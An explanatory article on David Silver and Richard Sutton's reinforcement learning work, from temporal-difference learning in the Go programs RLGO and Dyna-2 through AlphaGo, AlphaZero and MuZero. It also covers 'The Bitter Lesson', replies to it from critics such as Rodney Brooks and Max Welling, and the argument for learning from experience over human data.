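# David Silver and Richard Sutton on learning from experience and the Bitter Lesson

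## Silver, Sutton and learning to play Go in Alberta

David Silver and Richard Sutton are computer scientists known for their work on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible over time. Both believe that AI advances mainly through general methods of learning and search that use a system's own experience, and that knowledge people build in by hand matters less in the long run. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known statement of this view. More than a decade earlier, the two had worked together at the University of Alberta in Canada on a much narrower problem, the board game Go.

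Sutton moved to Alberta in 2003. He and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, had developed much of the basic theory of reinforcement learning, for which they received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Silver came to Alberta as a doctoral student. His thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go* (2009), lists Sutton first among its examiners, ahead of Martin Müller, a computer Go specialist who wrote several papers with Silver and Sutton. Silver later joined the AI company DeepMind, where he led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. Both men now have their own laboratories.

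### Rewards, values and predictions

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by enclosing them. The full board has 19 × 19 intersections and more than 10^170 possible positions. The effect of a move may not show until hundreds of moves later. Much of the Alberta work used the smaller 9 × 9 board, on which beginners often learn.

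A Go program is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and can learn from what follows. The program observes the position and acts by placing a stone. Go was a test case for a much wider class of problems. Sutton (2007), in *iCORE Annual Report 2007*, put backgammon in the same class as inventory management and the control of robots, because in all of them an action changes the value of later ones.

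The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. For Go, Silver and Sutton set it to 0 during play, then 1 for a win or 0 for a loss at the end. This gives no direct guidance mid-game, so the agent learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation. With this reward, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing moves, such as picking the move that leads to the position with the highest value.

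To learn values, the agent needs experience, the data it gets by acting in the world or in a simulation and observing the results. In self-play, it gets this data by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. It can also use search, which means using computation to examine possible future moves before choosing one.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, corrects an earlier prediction by means of a later one, without waiting for the final outcome. When the agent goes from position s to position s′ and receives reward r, it changes its estimate for s as follows:

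V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the later estimate and the earlier one. The step size α sets how much of that difference to correct. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and in Go it can be 1. Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, then at 0.60 after the next moves. With r = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the new value of the earlier position is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51. The program can make this update before the game ends. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads from final positions back to earlier ones.

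The obvious alternative to temporal-difference learning is Monte-Carlo evaluation, which plays each game to the end and averages the results. It introduces no error from faulty intermediate estimates, but the result of a game depends on every later move, good or bad, so the averages are noisy and need many games to settle. Temporal-difference learning reduces this noise but introduces some bias.

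### A million small patterns

Strong Go players talk about "shape", the way nearby stones work together. Commercial programs of the time used databases of such patterns, which experts had spent years entering by hand. Silver, Sutton and Müller argued in *Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go* (2007) that this had not worked well because experts find their knowledge of shape hard to put into rules, and because the rules interact in unpredictable ways. Other researchers had trained programs on records of expert games. These programs predicted about 40% of the experts' moves but played poorly, perhaps because they copied moves without evaluating the positions.

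Silver and colleagues instead listed every possible arrangement of black stones, white stones and empty points within small rectangles of the board. Each arrangement became a feature, a yes-or-no test of whether the pattern was present. Each feature had a weight, a number representing how much the pattern helped or harmed. The program added up the weights of all the patterns in a position and converted the total into a chance of winning between 0 and 1. The weights began at zero, and the program adjusted them by temporal-difference learning as it played against itself. The designers did supply the symmetries of the board, so a pattern and its mirror image shared a weight.

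Silver and colleagues began on a 5 × 5 board, playing against a simple program that counts the empty points next to each group of stones. Of the single pattern sizes, 2 × 2 did best and eventually won more than 80% of games. Smaller patterns could express too little, and larger ones were too numerous to learn in 100,000 training games. Combining several sizes raised the win rate to more than 90%. For 9 × 9 Go, they started training on the small board and carried the weights over to larger ones, ending with about 1.5 million weights.

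The learned weights matched common advice to beginners that connected stones are strong and a lone stone in the corner is bad. On a public server where Go programs play one another, the program reached an Elo rating of 1070. A player rated 200 points higher than its opponent wins about 75% of games, and one rated 500 points higher wins about 95%. A version with extra features, which also registered the empty points next to a group of stones, reached 1140. A version with the original features and a conventional search reached 1210, though over only 43 games. The strongest programs were rated 1860. Silver and colleagues identified the program's main weakness as a narrow view of the board, which led it to make moves that looked good locally, such as adding stones to a group it could no longer save.

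### Learning that never settles

One set of weights has to work for every position, and a pattern that is bad on average may be right in the current game. More features would ease this problem, but no computer could store a separate value for every position. Sutton, Silver and Anna Koop, then a master's student of Sutton's, instead let the weights keep changing.

In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver distinguished converging, where an agent settles on the best single solution, from tracking, where it keeps adapting to its present situation. They argued that tracking can work better even when the rules stay fixed, as they do in Go, because an agent with limited memory can specialise in the part of the world where it currently is. Researchers had commonly assumed that an agent needs to keep adjusting only if the world itself changes.

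Koop (2008) showed the effect in a very small world in her master's thesis, *Investigating Experience*. An agent wanders at random among ten adjoining black cells and ten adjoining white ones, and nothing else in the world changes over time. The agent must predict the colour of its cell, which it sees on only some of the steps, and its whole memory is one adjustable number. The best fixed prediction is 50% black, which gives an average error of 0.69 on the measure she used. An agent that made large corrections after each look cut this to 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, and to 0.45 when it looked on only 20%.

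The Go experiment used a 5 × 5 board and the pattern features. The converging player trained on 250,000 games of self-play from the empty board and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking player started with no training. Before each of its moves it played 10,000 games against itself from the current position, and learned from those. Koop gives the results of 200 games for each set of patterns:

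| Largest pattern | Tracking player's wins as Black | As White | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 82% | 43% | 62.5% |
| 2 × 2 | 90% | 71% | 80.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% |

Black moves first and wins 5 × 5 Go with perfect play, so the overall column gives the fair comparison. The converging player fell further behind as the patterns became richer, even though richer patterns let fixed weights represent more.

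The experiment is weaker evidence that tracking saves computation. The tracking player used less than half the computing time, but Koop trained the converging player afresh for every game, whereas in practice one could train it once and reuse the weights. The tracking player could also compute between moves, which its opponent could not. The result therefore supports search as much as continual learning, and in the Alberta group's later work the two are nearly the same. Sutton has continued to support the wider case for continual learning. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme that he wrote with colleagues, recommends the tracking paper to readers interested in the subject.

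### Dyna-2 and its two memories

By 2007 a different kind of search, Monte-Carlo tree search, had transformed computer Go. It plays thousands of simulated games from the current position and stores the early positions of those games in a tree. It scores each stored position by the average result of the games that passed through it, and plays more games through the promising branches. Beyond the edge of the tree, a simple rule picks the moves until the game ends. The method starts each search with almost no knowledge of Go, and it treats every position separately, so after finding how to answer a threat in one branch, it has to find the same answer again in the next.

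Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, combined this kind of simulation with learned patterns. They built on Dyna, a design of Sutton's from 1990, in which an agent applies one learning rule both to real experience and to experience that it simulates with a model of the world. In Go the rules supply a perfect model. The new design, Dyna-2, kept two sets of weights:

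1. The permanent memory holds weights from past games. For the Go experiments, Silver and colleagues trained it beforehand on 100,000 games of self-play.
2. The transient memory starts empty at the beginning of each game. Before every move, the program simulates as many games as time allows from the current position, and temporal-difference learning updates the transient weights after each simulated move.
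3. To judge a position, the program adds the contributions of both memories and turns the sum into a chance of winning.

The estimate is σ(φ·θ + φ̄·θ̄), where φ·θ is the total weight of the matching patterns in the permanent memory, φ̄·θ̄ is the same total for the transient memory, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the permanent memory contributes 0.4, which alone would mean a chance of about 60%. If the simulated games lead to a transient contribution of −1.0, the sum is −0.6 and the chance falls to about 35%. The transient memory therefore acts as a local correction to the program's general knowledge, and the program can discard it after the game without losing what it learned before.

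Silver and colleagues illustrate this with the "empty triangle", three stones bunched around an empty point. Players normally regard it as a clumsy shape, and the permanent memory can learn to give it a low value. In some positions it is the right move, and the transient memory can learn from simulated games to raise that value.

They tested the program, RLGO, against GnuGo, a well-known conventional program, at GnuGo's fastest and weakest setting. With the permanent memory alone, RLGO won 5% of games. With the transient memory alone, it did slightly better than plain Monte-Carlo tree search, and with both memories it did significantly better. So most of RLGO's strength came from learning during the game, although the general knowledge in its permanent memory gave it a better start.

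### Temporal-difference search

Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012), in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, examined the transient half of the design as a search method on its own. Temporal-difference search uses no tree. The program plays simulated games from the current position and updates its pattern weights after each simulated move, without waiting for the game to end. After the simulations, it picks the real move that leads to the best value. Because the weights belong to patterns, a result in one simulated game changes the value of every other position that contains the same patterns.

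The program had 969,894 binary features, covering all patterns in squares from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 at every place on the 9 × 9 board. Only about 200 of them match any one position, which keeps the calculation fast. The features are very simple by the standards of Go textbooks, where most patterns span a larger area.

Silver and colleagues compared this program with plain Monte-Carlo tree search at equal numbers of simulated games per move. When neither program had hand-made rules for its simulations, temporal-difference search was clearly stronger. When both used the hand-made simulation policy of Fuego, another Go program, temporal-difference search still did better, but its lead was not statistically significant beyond 2,000 simulations per move.

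The tree search ran about 6,000 simulated games a second and temporal-difference search about 2,000, so the same number of simulations took temporal-difference search about three times as long. On the 5 × 5 board, the tree search played almost perfectly and beat temporal-difference search. On a 15 × 15 board, at 10,000 simulations per move, temporal-difference search led by around 500 Elo points, but once Silver and colleagues allowed for its slower speed, the two methods were about level on the larger boards. Sharing knowledge between positions helps when there are too many positions to visit, but in these tests it did not help enough to put the new method ahead given equal time.

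Other tests support the argument for tracking. Using only 1 × 1 features, which record what is on each point, the program reached about 200 Elo with fixed weights and 1200 when it relearned the weights during play. The relearned weights also went out of date quickly. When the program chose its moves with weights it had computed six moves earlier, its rating dropped from 1700 to 1200, no better than ordinary learning without search.

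For play on the public server, Silver and colleagues combined Dyna-2 with alpha-beta search, the classical look-ahead method of chess programs, which examines the possible replies to each move to a certain depth. Their ratings compare with those of other programs as follows:

| Program on the 9 × 9 server | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RLGO, permanent memory and alpha-beta search | 1350 |
| Strongest programs trained on expert games | about 1700 |
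| Strongest conventional programs with hand-made patterns | about 1800 |
| Strongest earlier reinforcement learning programs | about 1850 |
| RLGO with Dyna-2 | 2030 |
| RLGO with Dyna-2 and alpha-beta search | 2130 |
| Strongest Monte-Carlo tree search programs | above 2600 |

RLGO beat every older approach, including programs with far more hand-made knowledge. It was still 470 points behind the best program, which should win about 94% of games between them.

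### Hand-made knowledge in the strongest programs

The programs at the top of that table, including Zen, Fuego and MoGo, used Go knowledge that people had built in. RLGO used some too. Silver and colleagues called its knowledge of the game minimal, which is true of its features. But they found that switching to Fuego's hand-made policy after the first few moves of each simulated game added around 300 points, and they kept that switch in their later experiments.

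Silver worked on MoGo as well, so he saw the question from both sides. Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang had created the program at the University of South Paris, and in 2007 it was the strongest in the world on the 9 × 9 board. Its simulated games followed a hand-made policy. Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tried to replace this policy with one that used RLGO's learned values. (UCT is the form of Monte-Carlo tree search in MoGo.)

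As a player, the learned policy was far better. With little randomness in its choices, it beat the hand-made policy in more than 90% of games. Inside the search the order reversed. Gelly and Silver ran 5,000 simulated games per move against GnuGo and counted the wins:

| Policy for the simulated games | Wins against GnuGo |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 8.9% |
| Learned policy | 9.4% |
| Hand-made policy | 48.6% |

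The learned policy was hardly better than chance. It was also much slower, at 150 simulated games a second against 4,300, but speed cannot explain these figures, because every version had the same number of simulations. Gelly and Silver then took 200 positions with known values and measured how closely the average result of the simulated games matched those values. The hand-made policy was again more accurate. They cautiously suggested that bias was the reason. Simulated games are useful if their average result is close to the position's true value. A strong policy whose mistakes all err in the same direction will produce games that seldom reflect how the real game would go, and a weaker policy with more balanced mistakes can give a better average.

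Learned knowledge did help when the tree search added a new position, which had no results yet. Gelly and Silver gave each new position RLGO's learned value, which the search then corrected as results came in. This raised MoGo's win rate against a stronger setting of GnuGo from 60% to 69% at 3,000 simulations per move, and it worked better than the hand-made starting values they tried. They concluded that learning could remove the need for built-in knowledge altogether, but their best version, which won 69%, still used the hand-made policy to play its simulated games.

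The larger gain in that paper came from a general technique that used no learned patterns. Gelly and Silver counted each simulated game's result towards the value of every move a player made later in that game, as if the player had made the move immediately. This gives rough estimates for many moves from few games, and it raised MoGo's win rate from 24% to 60%. It requires no knowledge of Go strategy, only the assumption that a good move now is often still good a little later.

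Silver returned to the policy that had failed in his thesis. With Gerald Tesauro, whose backgammon program had made temporal-difference learning famous, he trained a simulation policy for balance instead of strength, so that the two sides' errors would tend to cancel out over a game. By 2012, Silver and colleagues had reported that training the simulation policy directly led to the strongest Go programs in practice.

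## The Bitter Lesson and what Silver's Go programs show about it

When Silver finished his doctorate, the strongest Go programs still depended on hand-written knowledge. Over the next decade, his team at DeepMind removed most of it in a series of programs: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Sutton (2019) published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March, before MuZero appeared. He argued that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", and computer Go was one of his main examples.

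### Sutton's argument

Sutton began with cost. The price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. Most research projects are shorter than that, so researchers work as if the amount of computation were fixed. Adding their own knowledge of the problem is then one of the few ways to get better results. Sutton described what follows in four steps:

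1. Researchers often design their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
2. At first this works every time, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The third step is the least obvious. Sutton's reasons for it are partly about people. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less time for the other, and they become committed to the one they have chosen. He also thought that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system, making general methods harder to apply. He conceded that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but said that in practice they tend to, so a successful program that combines the two does not refute him.

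Sutton drew his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. A similar pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

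Sutton's advice goes further than this history. He recommended building in only "meta-methods", general methods an agent can use to find knowledge for itself. This advice also depends on the premise that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so any simple account of space, objects, other agents or symmetries will fall short. One can accept the history and reject the advice, because the winning methods also contained some human-designed structure. Sutton noted that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every place in an image.

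### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo used two neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of adjustable weights. A policy network, which suggested moves, was first trained to imitate human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. The news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* says the expert data came from more than 100,000 games. A value network learned from self-play to predict the winner. Monte-Carlo tree search combined the two networks with fast simulated games, much as MoGo's search had used its hand-made policy. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016, a stronger version won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

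Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), removed the human games, the hand-made features and the simulated games played to the end. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, had a single network that took in the stones on the board and the recent history, and produced move probabilities p and a value v. It learned as follows:

1. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself.
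2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations through a search tree. It favours moves with a high average value so far, and adds a bonus for moves that the network thinks likely but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, so the program does not have to play the game out.
3. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's first guess. The program uses π to choose its move.
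4. When the game ends, the program records the result z as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search uses 60% of its simulations on that move, training pushes the 10% towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess. Search and learning, Sutton's two general methods, improve each other in this way. Training adjusts the value estimate to match the final result, as in Monte-Carlo evaluation, and does not use temporal-difference learning.

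After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, against 48 for its opponent. A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues rated the programs at five seconds per move:

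| Program | Human games and hand-made features | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

In a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the three-day result to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise. But the ratings show that most of the improvement came before the human knowledge was removed. Master used the same kind of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and simulated games. It was rated 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero added another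 327. That last gain suggests that the human knowledge had become a hindrance, but Silver and colleagues removed several things at once, so it is unclear from the match which mattered.

They also trained a copy of the network only to predict expert moves. It got 60.4% of them right and was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. This fits Sutton's second and third steps. But the copy wasn't trained further through self-play, so the experiment shows the limits of imitation more than the limits of starting with human knowledge, which Master tests better.

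AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that were new to professionals. It was slow to learn "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, though human beginners learn them early. Teaching it about ladders might have saved some computation, even if it made no difference in the end.

### One method for three games

AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack those symmetries. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games, though they trained a separate copy for each. It then played 100 games against a leading program in each game,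 at one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Training | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 44 million games, 9 hours | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 24 million games, 12 hours | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 21 million games, 34 hours | 60, 0, 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 TPUs playing the games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning in games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong.

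AlphaZero supports Sutton's argument better than his own chess example, Deep Blue. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, searched on a massive scale but, like Stockfish, evaluated positions using features designed by human experts. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions itself. It also concentrated on promising moves and examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Each of its evaluations took far more computation, so a program can put more computation into search without examining more positions.

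The Go result shows that a program may need more training when knowledge is left out. AlphaZero won without the symmetries, but it had played more than four times as many training games as its opponent. In chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues tried replacing a board-shaped description of the possible moves with a plain list. Training was slightly slower, and the final strength was almost the same. Both results fit Sutton's view that built-in structure helps early and matters less later, but the chess and shogi test is more direct evidence because the two Go programs also differed in other ways.

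### Search without the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out where each possible move would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, including Silver, 2019) introduced MuZero, which instead learns a world model, a prediction of what its actions will cause. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible move. A third produces move probabilities and a value from each hidden state. MuZero then runs tree search on these hidden states much as AlphaZero did on real positions.

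In training, the model predicts five steps ahead along a game that the program has played. The training corrects only the rewards, values and move probabilities, so the hidden state can ignore any detail that does not help with those. For the video games, where rewards arrive during play, the value learns from this target:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here u₁ to uₙ are the rewards the program received over the next n steps, ν is the search's estimate of the value after them, and γ discounts later rewards as before. This is temporal-difference learning over several steps, so Silver was again using the method he had used in Alberta, now in a program that no longer needed the rules for its search.

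MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of human testers' level. The best earlier program, R2D2, which learned without a model, reached 1,921% with almost twice as much experience.

MuZero's model was less useful for search in Atari than in Go. At Go, MuZero matched a program that knew the rules, even when it searched for 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search brought small gains that stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested this might be because the model was less accurate. Search still helped during training. When they replaced the training method with one that used no search, the program learned the game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score.

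Across the four programs, the knowledge changed as follows:

| Program | What Silver's team removed | What stayed built in |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Some of the reliance on hand-made evaluation | Human games, hand-made features, simulated games, rules, symmetries, network design, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features, simulated games | Rules and scoring, symmetries, network design, tree search |
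| AlphaZero | Symmetries, separate tuning for each game | Rules, typical game length and number of legal moves, network design, tree search |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Network design, tree search, the choice of what the model predicts |

Even with MuZero, the game itself still applied the rules and reported the rewards.

### Silver on human knowledge

Sutton's essay was about knowledge that researchers build into a system. He did not object to human data, and counted speech recognition systems that learn from huge training sets among the successes. Silver goes further and wants to move beyond human data too. In *Is Human Data Enough?*, a Google DeepMind podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry released in April 2025, he contrasted large language models, which depend on human data and feedback, with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, his examples of systems that surpassed people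 by learning for themselves. AlphaGo is an imperfect example because it began with human games. Silver presented learning from experience as a path that AI needs to explore to reach superintelligence.

He gave a reason in a talk that September, which Harris (2025) reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. He said that supplying a system with what people already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. In 2017, the AlphaGo Zero team had given more practical reasons, saying that expert data can be expensive or unavailable and may limit performance.

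The abstract of Silver's talk that November, *The Era of Experience* (2025), called the move from human data to experience "inevitable". It also described DiscoRL, a system that discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any that people had designed. Sutton had advised researchers to build methods of discovery into their systems, and DiscoRL finds part of those methods automatically.

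In other respects Silver has been more careful than Sutton was in the essay. He and his colleagues listed the knowledge that remained in their programs, and said that the AlphaGo Zero method applied most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. They also thought some of Stockfish's specialised techniques would probably make AlphaZero stronger, but left them out to test learning from self-play alone.

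### Human design in another place

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved into designing and training networks. People designed convolution, for example, so that a network would not have to learn separately that an object can appear anywhere in an image. They also design the rest of the network, choose how to train it and label the training examples. Brooks thought that making a network learn everything would require many orders of magnitude more computation.

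Silver's programs support his point about the design of networks. AlphaGo Zero used residual connections, a technique from image recognition that lets information skip past layers. These added more than 600 Elo points when tested in AlphaGo, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Each change added more than the 327 points that separated Master from AlphaGo Zero. Shimon Whiteson of Oxford, quoted in *A Turing Award for deep learning* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, concluded that the history of AI is one of successfully building in human knowledge. He said researchers tried many ideas and discarded the 99% that failed.

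Sutton's defenders can reply that these ideas are not knowledge of Go. The same kind of network worked for photographs, three board games and Atari, whereas a table of Go patterns is useless in chess. This reply is consistent with the claim that general methods win, but it weakens the advice to build in only methods of discovery, because convolution is an assumption about space, which is on Sutton's list of things to leave out. A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested a more useful rule, which is to build in constraints that exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones. The symmetries of Go satisfy this rule, but a ban on ugly shapes would not, because it would sometimes exclude the best move.

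Later research has tended to support the broader claim. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* article cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the essay's principles. It also cites a comparison of reinforcement learning methods that learn a policy and a value function together, in which general techniques for stabilising neural network training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. People also invented those general techniques, so the comparison does not answer Brooks's objection.

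Brooks also questioned whether computation would keep getting cheaper. He cited computer architects who said that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. At that rate, a chip's computing power would grow by only about 40% in ten years. But Sutton's argument depends on the overall cost of computation, which specialised chips such as those that trained AlphaZero can reduce. Brooks anticipated this objection and replied that people have to design those chips too, and that the chips favour existing kinds of network. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a method, including energy and human work. Sutton does not do this in his essay, and a method that works best in the long run may still be the wrong choice for a small robot with a limited battery.

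### Scarce data and costly mistakes

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, raised a different problem in his 2019 reply, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He argued that whether AI needs human-designed models depends on how much data is available. When examples are few, many explanations fit them equally well, and a learner needs some prior assumption to choose between them because more computation does not supply the missing information.

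In Go it does, because a computer that knows the rules can turn computation into as much experience as needed. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. The rules also determine who has won, so every game ends with a clear and correct reward. Few problems outside games offer both abundant experience and a clear, correct reward.

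MuZero answers part of this objection. Welling expected that general AI would need reinforcement learning with a model of the world, and MuZero showed that an agent can learn such a model. A version that made better use of old experience scored a median of 731% of the human level with 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best earlier method with the same number of frames. But 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play, and there was no limit on how often the agent could lose. MuZero's model also assumed that an action always has the same result in the same state, and the method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

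At a panel with Silver in September 2025, two physicists described the problems with using reinforcement learning where there is no cheap simulator. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. She said an agent could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but one error could send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer objected more generally, according to Harris, that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and nearly free, but physical experiments always take time and money. Silver agreed that it is not always the right method. He recommended it for areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones.

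## Learning from experience or from human data

Large language models are the hardest case for the view that Silver and Sutton share. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers usually then train them further by other methods. By 2025 a single model could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, whereas AlphaZero had to be trained separately for each board game. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton accepted that human data had produced this breadth. But they thought it unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and expected agents to improve further mostly by learning from their own experience.

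### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system, or soon would. They said progress from supervised learning alone, where a system learns to reproduce examples of human data, was "demonstrably slowing".

The other part of the argument is that existing data, however much of it there is, cannot contain new theorems and technologies, because people don't know them yet. But a theorem that appears in no book may still follow from what the books contain, and a system that has learned from them might be able to derive it.

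According to Silver and Sutton, an agent needs data that gets better as the agent does. An agent will soon learn all it can from a fixed procedure for generating artificial examples. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the player.

Silver and Sutton's main example from outside games is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

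That is a thousand generated proofs for every human one, but we can infer little from this ratio about how much the human proofs mattered. A program rewarded only for complete proofs may almost never get a reward if it starts with random steps, so the human examples may have made the later learning possible. In this respect AlphaProof is more like the first AlphaGo, which started with human games, than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaProof also depended on a proof checker, which gives a clear and correct result for every attempt, as the rules of Go do.

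### Streams, actions and plans

Besides rewards based on measured consequences, Silver and Sutton proposed three changes to how AI systems learn and act. One is to replace short exchanges with long streams of experience. A language model typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. An agent with a long stream of experience would keep learning for months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and activity through wearable devices and adjust its advice to long-term trends. It could also recommend steps that help only later.

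Long-term goals provide little feedback along the way. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a founder who may wait ten years to find out whether a company succeeds. Sutton answered with temporal-difference learning. When the founder makes progress, the predicted outcome improves, which immediately reinforces the step that led to the progress. How well this works depends on how accurately the value function predicts outcomes. A founder cannot start enough companies to learn these values by repetition, as RLGO could from 100,000 games.

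The second change is in what an agent can do and observe. Early language models mostly read text from a user and replied in text. Some could also use software tools, first by copying human examples and later by running code and observing the result. By early 2025, prototype agents could operate a computer through the same screen and controls as a person. Silver and Sutton expected later agents to act on the physical world through digital connections, for instance by operating a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

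The third concerns planning. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often in imitation of human reasoning. Silver and Sutton thought that human language was highly unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that imitation would pass on human errors. A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world. This history supports the need for experiments, but it does not show that inherited knowledge is a bad place to start, since the physicists who replaced Newtonian mechanics had learned it first.

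Silver and Sutton suggested grounding an agent's plans in a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct the model using the results. A language model could still help by proposing actions or simulating their effects. Sutton told Patel that an agent learns its world model from everything it senses, of which the reward is a small but crucial part. That answers a common worry about reinforcement learning, that the reward is a single number and carries too little information to teach an agent about the world.

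### Do language models follow the Bitter Lesson?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's 2019 essay has become "a bit of biblical text" at the leading AI companies. He said researchers there routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from extra computation. They assume that language models qualify, because the models improve steadily with more computation.

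Sutton is less sure. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of their data and lose out to systems that learn from experience. They would then be another example of the Bitter Lesson, in which methods that rely on human knowledge lose to more general ones.

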